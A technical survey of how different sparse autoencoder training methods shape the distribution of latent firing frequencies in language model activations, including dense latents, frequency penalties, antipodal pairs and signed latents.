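Nobody seems to have published firing-rate histograms for plain L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs trained on the same activations with the same width and L0. Oozeer and colleagues counted dense latents under BatchTopK, but compared that count only with the count for their own variant. Many of the SAEs needed for a full comparison were trained for other purposes in several recent papers.

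*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim et al., 2026) compares ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with four other methods on two vision models and two language models, at three widths and three levels of L0. It measures how similar the latents are across training runs and what share are neither dead nor duplicates. Dead latents affect only the far left of the firing-rate histogram, so this share doesn't indicate how firing rates are distributed among live latents.

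Their artificial data would allow a direct test of how each method shapes the histogram. In the simplest setting, every true feature is equally common and an average of 60 are present at once, so the true histogram is a single spike, at about 2% for 3,072 features and 0.5% for 12,288. If an SAE trained on this data had a wide histogram, the spread would have to come from the method. Other settings make some features much more common than others, so they could show whether each method exaggerates or flattens real differences in frequency.

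These experiments also show how hard it is to give L1 SAEs the same number of active latents as the others. The TopK SAEs had exactly 60 active latents at every width. The L1 (ReLU) SAEs had 67.4 at the smallest width and 86.9 at the largest, so their mean firing frequencies were 12% and 45% higher than the TopK SAEs'.

The same decoder can produce different firing frequencies when paired with a different encoder. Choi and colleagues kept the decoders of their trained SAEs but replaced the encoders with a search for the best activation values on each input. For the ReLU SAEs with about 9,000 latents, L0 rose from 62.5 to 92.8, so the mean firing frequency rose by 48%. Two methods' histograms might therefore differ because of their encoders, even if both methods have found the same concepts.

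*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers more language models: Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Its BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have targets of 80 and 160 active latents, but its ReLU SAEs are trained with six different L1 coefficients. A fair comparison of histograms would require measuring the L0 of each ReLU SAE and choosing those close to 80 or 160. The L0 of the JumpReLU SAEs would also need checking, since their penalty only pulls L0 towards the target.

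Without such matching, a comparison of firing frequencies can be almost meaningless. *Mind the Tail* (2026) evaluates two L1 SAEs with L0 values of 6.75 and 150.69 alongside TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with L0 values of about 16 and 32. At equal width, mean firing frequency differs by a factor of 22 between the two L1 SAEs, compared with a factor of two between the TopK SAEs. Histograms of these frequencies would mostly show the effect of the L1 coefficient, not the difference between an L1 penalty and TopK.

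### Is it the activation function or the penalty?

The JumpReLU and Gated SAEs compared on Gemma 2 9B differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't establish why the JumpReLU SAEs have more dense latents. A reader of the paper asked online whether the cause was the activation function, the penalty or both, and suggested changing one at a time.

One of the authors replied that replacing JumpReLU with a ReLU wouldn't work in their setup. A ReLU has no separate threshold for their L0 penalty to train, so the change would amount to training a ReLU SAE without a sparsity penalty. They had found that letting the penalty train the other weights as well gave worse results than training the thresholds alone.

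They had tried the other change, replacing the L0 penalty with an L1 penalty. This worsened reconstruction at a given L0 enough that JumpReLU was not significantly better than a Gated SAE. But they had not checked how often the latents fired. The author guessed that the L1 penalty would remove the dense latents, because a Gated SAE is roughly a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 penalty.

Existing results offer some support for this guess. Gated SAEs can compute the same functions as JumpReLU SAEs, so the activation function alone can't explain the difference between them. TopK SAEs use a different activation function from JumpReLU SAEs, but both have the bump of dense latents and neither has an L1 penalty.

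However, the Gated loss also includes a second reconstruction, and its penalty trains the encoder directions as well as the thresholds. L1 and L0 penalties can produce the same firings when latents don't interact, so the penalty could be the cause only through overlap between latents or through its effect on the encoder during training.

A histogram of the JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, compared with the others at an L0 of about 70, would help distinguish these explanations. If the bump disappeared, removing it would not require the second reconstruction in the Gated loss. If the bump remained, the L1 penalty alone would not be enough to remove it. These SAEs were already trained, so making the histogram would only have required counting their firings.

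Dense latents may also partly explain why JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a different loss could reduce the number of dense latents, but warned that this might bring reconstruction back towards that of Gated SAEs. They thought it plausible that Gated SAEs already reconstruct nearly as well as possible at a given L0 without latents that fire very frequently.

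## Can a training penalty set the frequency distribution directly?

In Google DeepMind's 2025 research notes, Smith and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs with a penalty on high firing frequencies to test whether the SAEs can work without dense latents.

### Why the usual penalties don't limit the spread

An L0 penalty depends only on the latents' mean firing rate, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. If the frequent latent removes more reconstruction error, training will favour it. Smith and colleagues attribute the bump of dense latents in JumpReLU histograms to this preference, and note that much the same argument applies to TopK, where k fixes the mean.

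The same argument applies to BatchTopK, which fixes the mean number of active latents per input across a batch. An L1 penalty is also proportional to firing frequency for latents that fire at the same strength. None of the four mechanisms penalizes an extra firing more heavily when the latent already fires often.

### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues replace the L0 penalty with

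λ Σᵢ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

Here pᵢ is the firing frequency of latent i in the training batch, and p₀ is a chosen frequency scale. (The notes write ω instead of p.) The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part is negligible for latents that fire far less often than p₀, equals the first part at p₀, and exceeds it at higher frequencies. Smith and colleagues tried p₀ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.01.

The table compares three sets of latents that each supply 0.5 firings per token, with penalties in units of λ:

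| Latents | L0 penalty | p₀ = 0.1 | p₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a frequency of 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25.5 |
| Five at 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 500 at 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.55 |

As in the original JumpReLU recipe, the penalty trains only the thresholds. Under an L0 penalty, a threshold settles where one more firing would remove λ of squared error on average. Under the new penalty, one more firing has to remove

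λ(1 + 2pᵢ/p₀)

With p₀ = 0.1, this is 1.02λ for a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens, 3λ at 10% and 11λ at 50%. For an isolated latent, the threshold is the square root of this value, which is 1% higher than under L0 at a frequency of 0.1% and 3.3 times as high at 50%. A higher threshold also makes the latent fire less often, which reduces the penalty, so the threshold settles between the L0 value and the value calculated from the original frequency.

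This should worsen reconstruction at a given L0. A frequent latent stays off on tokens where firing would reduce the error by several times λ, while rare latents still fire on tokens where they reduce it by little more than λ. Moving some firings from the rare latents to the frequent one would reduce the total error without changing L0.

### Why not penalize only the square?

A simpler penalty would be λ Σᵢ pᵢ², which doesn't need a frequency scale. Smith and colleagues decided against it because it would also remove latents with very low frequencies. The mean of the squared frequencies equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so at a fixed mean L0, this penalty minimizes the variance and is lowest when every latent fires at the same frequency.

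At the low end, this happens because rare firings add almost nothing to the penalty. One more firing adds 2λpᵢ, which is 76 times smaller for a latent at a frequency of 0.00001 than for one at 0.00076, the mean in an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100. The rare latent's threshold therefore falls, and the latent fires on weaker and less reliable inputs until it is no longer rare. The linear part of the quadratic-frequency penalty prevents this by ensuring that every firing adds at least λ.

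### What happened to the histogram

Smith and colleagues used instruction-tuning data to train SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of the model in the 2024 comparison. They compared the new penalty with standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

The penalty largely eliminated latents with firing rates above 10%. It did not noticeably change the shape of the rest of the histogram, particularly with p₀ = 0.1. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard L0 penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. An SAE can therefore do without most dense latents and still reconstruct better than a Gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues had thought implausible.

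The other latents can fire more often than before even if the distribution keeps its shape. Suppose dense latents had supplied 20 of 70 firings per token. To keep L0 at 70 without them, the other latents would have to supply 70 firings instead of 50, so their mean frequency would rise by 40%. That is a shift of only about 0.15 on a log10 axis, which is easy to miss.

### Weighting interpretability by frequency

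Researchers often measure interpretability by having a language model explain each latent. Smith and colleagues gave the model texts on which the latent fires at various strengths, along with some on which it doesn't fire, and had the model write an explanation. The model then used the explanation to estimate how strongly the latent fires on new texts. The latent's score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

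The usual summary is the average score over all latents, which gives a latent that fires on half of all tokens the same weight as one that fires on one in a million. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by firing frequency:

Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of latent i. This is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing. For example, take an SAE with 9,990 latents that fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.8, and ten that fire on 50% and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.80, but the weighted average is 0.57 because the ten frequent latents supply a third of all firings.

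Smith and colleagues give a more extreme example. An SAE could use most of its latents for specific pairs of adjacent tokens, and reconstruct everything else with as many dense latents as the activation vector has entries. It would score very well on the plain average, even though the dense latents would do most of the reconstruction and be uninterpretable.

In the experiment, the plain averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs were slightly ahead of the JumpReLU variants. The weighted averages differed more. They fell as L0 rose for nearly all SAEs, and Gated SAEs seemed to have the best scores at low L0. The quadratic-frequency SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs, and their scores rose again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this and did not investigate it further.

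Latents that fired more often had lower scores at every level of sparsity, but the SAEs trained with the penalty at p₀ = 0.01 still had some latents that were both frequent and interpretable.

### Does the penalty only split frequent latents?

Five latents with the same decoder direction could replace one latent that has a frequency of 0.5, each firing on a different fifth of the original latent's tokens. Reconstruction and L0 would stay the same, but with p₀ = 0.1 the penalty would fall from 3λ to λ. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may simply promote this kind of splitting, and that the new latents may be as hard to interpret as the old one.

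The penalty doesn't train the encoder, so it can't split the frequent latent directly. It could do so indirectly by raising that latent's threshold. Reconstruction error would then increase on the tokens where the latent no longer fires, and training would adjust other latents to reduce it. Each of those latents could combine the original direction with something that distinguishes its share of the tokens, such as their topic.

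The results give some evidence against the simplest form of splitting. If five latents with the same low score replace one, the weighted average doesn't change, because their frequencies add up to the original frequency. The higher weighted scores suggest that something other than pure splitting happened. Splitting into latents with frequencies just below 10% should also have produced a shoulder in the histogram, like the one between 1% and 10% in Gated SAEs, which Smith and colleagues suspect may split frequent latents too. They report no noticeable change in that range. However, a few hundred new latents at a frequency of 0.1% would be hard to see among 131,000.

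Higher interpretability scores don't prove that the penalty improves the SAE either. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes that describes the penalty, pointed out that frequent latents might jointly represent something multidimensional that is present on most tokens. Each latent would then fire often and look uninterpretable on its own. Splitting them into rarer latents could raise the scores while making the SAE a less accurate description of the language model.

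The reader also objected that the penalty is ad hoc. The standard sparsity loss is related to minimizing the description length of the activations, but no comparable principle explains why the spread of frequencies should matter, or matter in this particular way.

A single frequent latent can even take fewer bits to record than several rarer ones. Recording whether a latent fires takes an average of one bit per token at a frequency of 0.5, and 0.47 bits at 0.1. If each latent is recorded separately, five latents at 0.1 need 2.3 bits in total, more than twice as many as the single latent at 0.5 that they replace. The quadratic-frequency penalty, however, is lower for the five.

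One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning, as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader agreed, but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this. Another researcher found it plausible that something like the reader's example was happening, and said they would probably have checked more if they had still been working on SAEs.

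Smith and colleagues also cautioned that they had not tested the SAEs extensively on practical tasks, such as steering a model or detecting concepts. They added that some frequent latents might be legitimate and others pathological, in which case a penalty on frequency alone would penalize both. Sun and colleagues later found that many dense latents have identifiable functions, which makes this concern more serious.

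### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty in its next large release, Gemma Scope 2. Lieberum and colleagues had trained the first Gemma Scope with a plain L0 penalty. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used the penalty around a target L0 and added a second penalty on high-frequency latents. They do not give a formula for the second penalty.

The "quadratic L0 penalty" in Gemma Scope 2 penalizes deviation from a target L0. It is different from the quadratic-frequency penalty, despite the similar name. Only the added frequency penalty targets the right end of the histogram, where the latents that fire most often are.

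McDougall and colleagues measured firing frequencies on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 51 million tokens). With an "aggressive version" of the frequency penalty, no latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the models in the release used a frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming. They also used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which trains smaller subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Smith and colleagues had listed combining the frequency penalty with the Matryoshka loss as untested.

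The lack of dense latents in these SAEs therefore can't show that the Gemma 3 models lack directions that are active on most tokens. Even without dense latents, the latents that fired more often in the Gemma 3 1B SAEs still had slightly lower interpretability scores.

A limit of 10% is also much stricter for narrow SAEs. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, the mean frequency is 0.6%, so the limit is only 16 times the mean. With a million latents and an L0 of 50, the limit is about 2,000 times the mean.

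### Giving each latent a target frequency

Training can also target a firing rate for each latent. Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes on sparse autoencoders include a penalty that pulls the average activation of every hidden unit towards the same small value, such as 0.05.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) uses several targets instead. Its method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into equal groups, ten by default, and gives each group its own target frequency. In the main experiments, the targets fall from 10% to 0.1%, by a constant ratio from each group to the next.

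The method has no sparsity penalty. An ordinary optimizer trains all the weights except the encoder offsets, to minimize reconstruction error. Every 50 steps, a separate rule adjusts the offsets according to how often each latent has fired recently:

- If a latent fired more often than its target, the rule lowers its offset by a small fraction of its highest recent pre-activation.
- If it fired on fewer than one token in a million, the rule raises its offset by a small fraction of the group's average highest pre-activation.
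- Otherwise the offset stays the same.

The "target" is therefore closer to an upper limit. A latent with a target of 10% can keep firing at 0.01% indefinitely. If all latents reached their targets, an SAE with 66,000 latents would have about 1,600 active per token. But Chen and colleagues found its reconstruction error comparable to that of a TopK SAE with k = 300, and the two methods performed about equally well at the same L0. Its actual L0 was therefore probably around 300, so most latents must have fired well below their targets.

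The limit isn't absolute either, because offsets can't fall below −1. Without this floor, the rule would keep lowering the offset of a latent for a very common concept until the latent stopped firing. Several latents in the trained SAE fired on more than 10% of tokens, even though no group had a target above 10%.

### How closely must the frequencies match?

Chen and colleagues chose this approach after experiments on artificial data with known features. They forced latents to fire at various frequencies and measured how many features the SAE recovered. Recovery was high only when the latents' firing frequency was within a certain range, starting at about the features' own frequency. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Chen and colleagues call this "neuron resonance" and give the range as roughly

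f ≲ p ≲ min(√f, d × f)

Here f is the feature's frequency, p is the latent's, and d is the number of entries in the activation vector. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

The range is narrow in their artificial data, which has few dimensions, but it can be much wider in language models, which have thousands, even when the data has far more features than dimensions, the condition under which they describe it as narrow. For the model in their main experiments, d is 1,536. A latent that fires on anywhere from 0.01% to 1% of that model's tokens could learn a feature that appears on one token in 10,000. For a feature that appears on one token in ten million, the range extends to 1,536 times the feature's frequency.

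If the formula holds for real activations, a latent can learn the right direction and still fire much more often than the concept occurs. Its frequency would then depend largely on its target, and most of its firings could be false positives.

### What the recovery theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature. The proof assumes that each activation vector combines a bounded number of features with random directions, and that any two features rarely occur together. With high probability, each feature then gets a latent that points in almost exactly the same direction, and the number of training steps this takes doesn't grow with the number of features.

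The simplified version has a single group of latents, a fixed offset, a smoothed ReLU and latents that don't influence one another during training. Because of the last simplification, the theorem requires an enormous SAE. The width must be at least about

n × (1/p)^(1/h²)

where n is the number of features and h measures how strong a feature is when present. With three equally strong features per input, 1/h² is 3, so latents that fire on 1% of inputs would require a million latents per feature. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, a few latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues explain that once one latent has learned a feature, the feature disappears from the remaining error, so other latents are free to learn something else.

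The theorem's most important condition for the frequency histogram is that no feature is much rarer than the most common one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the wide range of frequencies that motivates using several groups.

Chen and colleagues tested unequal frequencies separately, using artificial data in which half the features were rarer than the rest. With a single target, recovery dropped significantly once the rare features were less than about 0.3 times as frequent as the common ones. With several groups, the SAE still recovered a good share of the rare features when they were less than a tenth as frequent. This supports using a range of targets, but the data had only two frequencies, whereas firing frequencies in real SAEs differ by factors of thousands.

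### Group Bias Adaptation on a language model

The main experiments used the outputs of MLP blocks in three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 million training tokens of code or Wikipedia text. Group Bias Adaptation reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same L0, and better than an L1 penalty or a version with a single target. Its latents were also more similar across training runs than TopK's, but L1's were more similar than Group Bias Adaptation's in three of four comparisons. In the 2026 version of the paper, which adds Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues report that 99% of latents stayed alive.

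They also varied the number of groups and the highest and lowest targets. A highest target of 5% led to worse reconstruction, so they recommend setting it between 10% and 50%. The worse reconstruction at 5% fits the evidence from JumpReLU that frequent latents help reconstruction. With a high enough highest target and at least ten groups, the other settings made little difference.

Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method needs little tuning. It might need little tuning because the latents settle at similar frequencies whatever their targets, which would suggest that the activations largely determine the distribution. Or the frequencies might follow the targets, in which case quite different histograms allow equally good reconstruction. Comparing the histograms from these runs would help show which is true.

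### Limiting the number of tokens per latent

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAE sets frequencies more rigidly. TopK keeps the k highest latent values for each token. Feature Choice instead keeps each latent's m highest values across the batch, so every latent fires exactly m times. In the four-token example with m = 2, all five latents would have a frequency of 0.5. The rule would drop A's value of 3.1 on token 4 but keep C's value of 1 on token 2, because it compares each value only with the same latent's values on other tokens.

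With the same m for every latent, the histogram is a single spike. Ayonrinde considers this natural if all latents are equally informative, but notes that the latents of existing SAEs have very different frequencies. The preferred version therefore gives latents different quotas that follow a Zipf curve:

mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

where i is the latent's rank by frequency. For activations the size of GPT-2 small's, Ayonrinde found α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8.

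The narrowest SAEs in the experiments have 3,072 latents, with 0.8% of them active per token. The curve implies that the most frequent latent in these SAEs fires on about 52% of tokens, that the rarest fires on 0.13%, and that 33 latents are dense. These values are fixed before the quotas are applied to any activations.

Training starts with Mutual Choice, which closely resembles BatchTopK, and an extra loss for "dying" latents. A latent counts as dying if it is among the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. Like AuxK, the extra loss trains these latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. An optional second stage then imposes the quotas. Ayonrinde reports that replacing the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions harms the model's predictions less than it does with a TopK SAE of equal sparsity.

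The quotas also guarantee that no latent is dead, but they make very rare latents impossible. With batches of 1,536 tokens, even a latent with a quota of one fires on 0.065% of tokens. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear in about one batch in 65, but its latent would have to fire in every batch.

The Zipf curve comes from measurements of existing SAEs. To set its parameters, Ayonrinde suggests either fitting it to another trained SAE of the same size or searching for values that work well. In the first case, the new SAE's histogram is modeled on the older one's, including any effects of the older training method.

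The two methods' target distributions also differ in shape. Group Bias Adaptation's equal groups would give a roughly flat histogram on a logarithmic axis if latents reached their targets, whereas Ayonrinde's quotas give one that rises towards the rarest latents. Gao and colleagues found a roughly Gaussian shape for TopK. Both methods reconstruct at least about as well as TopK in their own tests, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has the right frequency distribution.

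## Do very frequent latents come from the activations or from the training method?

Gated SAEs and SAEs trained with a frequency penalty have few dense latents, but this doesn't explain why TopK and ordinary JumpReLU SAEs learn them. The activations might contain signals that are present on most tokens, or training might produce frequent latents whatever the activations contain. Sun and colleagues tried to tell which explanation is right by deleting part of the activations and retraining the SAEs.

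### Removing the directions that dense latents use

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 1 billion tokens of web text. The dense latents span a subspace, which contains every vector that can be built by scaling and adding those latents' directions. They deleted the part of each activation vector that lies in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents. They did this at two widths, 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

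The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, though it should have learned some along other directions if training produced them regardless of the data. At both widths, its histogram has far fewer latents at the high-frequency end than those of the original SAE and the control. Sun and colleagues describe the difference without giving counts. Their earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports the stronger result that no new dense latents appeared.

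This result is more informative because TopK fixes the number of latents active on each token. The remaining latents have to replace the dense ones' firings, which could easily have pushed some of their firing rates above 10%.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether dense latents are a sign of unfinished training. In every SAE in the experiment, the number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps and stayed stable, so more training with the same loss doesn't remove them. This rules out a temporary side effect of the loss, but a lasting one would produce the same result.

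The control deletes the same number of latents but not necessarily the same amount of variance. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens accounts for 300 times as much squared activation as one that fires equally strongly on 0.1%, so deleting the dense subspace probably changed the data much more than the control did. A control that removed the same amount of variance from other directions would be a stricter test.

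Even with a perfect control, the experiment would show only that dense latents depend on this subspace. Similarly, deleting the directions for Arabic script would stop an SAE from learning Arabic latents, but it wouldn't show how many latents another SAE would use for Arabic, or how often each would fire. All the SAEs in the experiment use TopK, and another method might represent the same subspace with latents that fire less often.

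### One direction, two latents

Latent activations in a standard SAE can't be negative, so a latent can add its decoder direction but can't subtract it. Suppose the activation vectors vary along a dense direction with a coefficient that follows a standard normal distribution, which is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the other half. The SAE then needs two latents with opposite decoder directions, called an antipodal pair, to represent both positive and negative coefficients.

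The firing frequencies depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Each latent of the pair | One signed latent | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 61.7% | 3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 31.7% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 74% |

(The last column assumes that a latent's value is accurate whenever it fires.)

Every row has the same direction, and its coefficient is almost never exactly zero, but the number of dense latents it produces depends on the threshold. The pair gives two dense latents at thresholds of 0.5 and 1, and none at 2. At a threshold of 1.5, each latent of the pair fires on 6.7% of tokens and the signed latent fires on 13.4%. The SAE with the pair would therefore have no dense latents and the SAE with the signed latent would have one, although the pair together fires on exactly the same tokens as the signed latent.

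The firing rate depends on the threshold relative to the spread of the coefficient. If the coefficient's standard deviation were 10 instead of 1, a threshold of 1 would let each side fire on 46% of tokens. At a given sparsity penalty, directions with high variance are therefore the most likely to produce dense latents.

An SAE could replace the pair with one ordinary latent by moving the decoder's offset c. If c were three standard deviations below the average, the coefficient relative to it would almost always be positive, so one latent could cover the whole direction. But with a threshold of 1, that latent would fire on 97.7% of tokens, compared with 31.7% for the pair combined. With an L0 penalty of λ = 1, the total loss would be 0.99 for the single latent and 0.52 for the pair. An L1 penalty would also be lower for the pair, because the single latent's value would average about 3, while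 the sum of the pair's values would average at most 0.8.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains antipodal pairs with a solvable model in which all the data lie along one line. The loss has an L1 penalty, and the latents must be non-negative. In the best solution, a sparse variable gets one latent and a dense variable gets two opposite ones.

This is partly because, ignoring shrinkage, the L1 penalty is lowest when the offset equals the variable's median. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median equals the minimum, so all other values lie above the offset and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the offset, and the SAE needs two latents.

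Dorrell therefore attributes the pairs to the training objective. This is compatible with the deletion experiment, because the activations can contain a dense signal that the rule against negative values splits in two.

### Antipodal pairs in trained SAEs

To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues compare each latent with every other latent. They multiply the cosine similarity of the two encoder directions by that of the two decoder directions, and take the highest product as the latent's antipodality score. Two exactly opposite latents have a score of (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found that scores approach 1 only when both similarities are close to −1.

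Most dense latents have high scores, and most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The trend appears in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B and in a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The workshop paper also reports that the two latents in a pair never fire together, as expected if they represent opposite sides of one direction. Neither paper tests L1 or BatchTopK SAEs.

If nearly all dense latents come in pairs, 100 of them represent only about 50 directions. The bump at the right end of a TopK or JumpReLU histogram would then contain about twice as many latents as there are dense directions.

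The two latents of a pair can fire at different rates. In the normal example, suppose the offset is one standard deviation below the average and the threshold is 1. The positive side then fires on 50% of tokens and the negative side on 2.3%, so only the positive side is dense. The offset seems to matter in real SAEs too, since Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents nearly parallel to it. These latents strengthen or weaken the offset, which the decoder adds on every token.

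A workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (2025), also finds nearly antipodal pairs and reports that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. This alignment would fit the effect of spread in the example. The later results of Sun and colleagues are less clear-cut, since one pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, but the other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components.

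### What signed latents do to the count

Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. One of their latents is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. A conventional SAE would need two latents to represent both sides of this contrast, or would miss one of them.

For signed latents, firing has to mean having a nonzero value, because counting only positive values would miss the negative side. Merging a pair then adds their firing frequencies. This lowers the number of dense latents by one if both were dense, and raises it by one if each fired on between 5% and 10% of tokens.

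Merging pairs can't change the mean firing frequency, which is k divided by the number of latents. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, k is about a tenth of the number of entries in the activation vector, and there are 16 latents per entry. The mean is therefore about 1/160, or 0.6%, for both TopK and AbsTopK on all four language models. Each merged pair frees one latent to learn something else. Zhu and colleagues report reconstruction, probing and steering results, but no firing frequencies, so it is unclear how many dense latents AbsTopK SAEs have.

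Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, modified the Gated SAE so that its latents can be negative as well as positive. Each latent takes a positive value above an upper threshold, a negative value below a lower one, and zero in between. They tested the design on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream in both Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, which are language models.

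At about 64 active latents per token, between 3.9% and 76.7% of latents fired with each sign on at least 32 held-out tokens, depending on the model, the kind of activations and the width of the SAE. The training method made an even larger difference. On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, 94% of the live latents in an AbsTopK SAE had roughly balanced positive and negative sides, compared with 5% in a Sign-Aware Gated SAE of the same width and nearly the same L0. Both SAEs allow negative values and were trained on the same activations, so the activations alone can't determine how many latents are two-sided.

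A likely reason is that AbsTopK, like TopK, sets no minimum activation size, so weak interference of either sign can make a latent fire. The Sign-Aware Gated SAE can learn thresholds that exclude this interference.

A latent with two active sides doesn't necessarily represent two opposite concepts. In a blinded check, Wieciech and colleagues could rarely name an opposition between a latent's two sides with any method they tested, including their own. Some latents may combine unrelated things that seldom occur together. The two sides can still have opposite effects. Wieciech and colleagues found that one signed latent could push the language model's behaviour in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents did not.

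On the MLP outputs of Pythia-1B, 73.7% of the latents in an ordinary Gated SAE with 32,768 latents were dead, compared with 0.2% in a signed one with 16,384. Dividing an L0 of 64 by the number of live latents gives a mean firing frequency of 0.74% for the ordinary SAE and 0.39% for the signed one. Merging pairs of latents into signed ones should raise the mean, but the signed SAE had so many fewer dead latents that its mean was lower. The reported results don't cover dense latents, so the right-hand bump could have grown or shrunk.

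### What dense latents respond to

If dense latents represent real signals, at least some of them should have recognizable functions. Sun and colleagues looked for these in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which use JumpReLU and have about 16,000 latents at each layer. They sorted dense latents with automated tests:

| Function | Test |
|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation above 0.4 in size with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start |
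| Current topic of the text, in middle layers | Steering moves the generated text towards the expected topic in more than 75% of the cases where the topic changes |
| Output entropy (how spread out the next-token prediction is) | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten output directions with the least direct effect on the predicted token |
| Initial letter of the next token, in the last layer | At least 90 of the 100 tokens the latent most promotes or most suppresses start with the same character |
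| Word class, mainly in early layers | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing, with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Some of these signals would be useful on almost every token. For example, a language model needs information about the current token's position in the sentence to predict a full stop, so it makes sense for the activations to carry that information all the time.

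The evidence for some of the other functions is weaker. At layer 25, 0.4% of latents pass the test for output entropy, but they make up 40% of the dense latents. Removing the information along the direction of one of these latents changed the entropy of the predictions much more than doing the same for random latents. Other latents that pass the test had almost no effect, so the 40% is not the share of dense latents that control entropy.

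The topic latents are also hard to interpret. One pair at layer 12 seems to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each side of the pair and used another language model to judge which side's examples the output resembled. It rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. The pair might track whichever topic is current, or represent something general that nobody has named.

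Even when a latent tracks a real signal, its firing rate can depend on how the SAE divides that signal. Layer 25 has 114 latents for initial letters, of which 21 are dense, and these 21 make up a fifth of all dense latents at that layer. A latent for tokens that begin with "r" fires on 16% of tokens, while one for tokens that begin with "br" fires on only 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this range to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents take over parts of a broad one. An SAE that split every initial-letter latent by the token's second letter might have no dense letter latents, even though the language model's activations would be the same.

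Sun and colleagues say they explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse signals, and they attribute some of the variation near the 10% cut-off to SAE training. In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents with firing rates just above 5% and 10% jumps from layer to layer, but the numbers above 20% and 30% do not. All these numbers are stable in layers 5 to 23 and rise in the last two layers. The deletion experiment used the last layer, where dense latents are unusually common and the letter latents appear, so its result may hold less strongly in the middle layers.

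### The same subspace with different latents

The workshop paper by Sun and colleagues also compares SAEs trained from different random starting weights. The dense latents span much the same subspace in each SAE, but the individual latents differ. This supports the view that the subspace is a property of the activations, and suggests that one shouldn't treat each dense latent as a separate concept in the language model.

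Two SAEs could have identical histograms without having a single dense latent in common. For example, suppose the coefficients along two perpendicular directions are independent and standard normal. Rotating both directions by the same angle within their plane gives new coefficients that are also independent and standard normal. Antipodal pairs of latents along the rotated directions reconstruct the data equally well, and at a threshold of 1, each latent still fires on 15.9% of tokens. Training therefore favors no particular angle, and the one an SAE learns depends on its random initialization.

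Sparse signals usually don't have this freedom. If each of two coefficients is zero on most tokens, rotating the directions would make both latents fire whenever either signal is present, which would raise L0. But latents that aren't dense may also vary between runs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the latents that rarely match across runs concentrate in small subspaces that do recur. These latents need not be dense.

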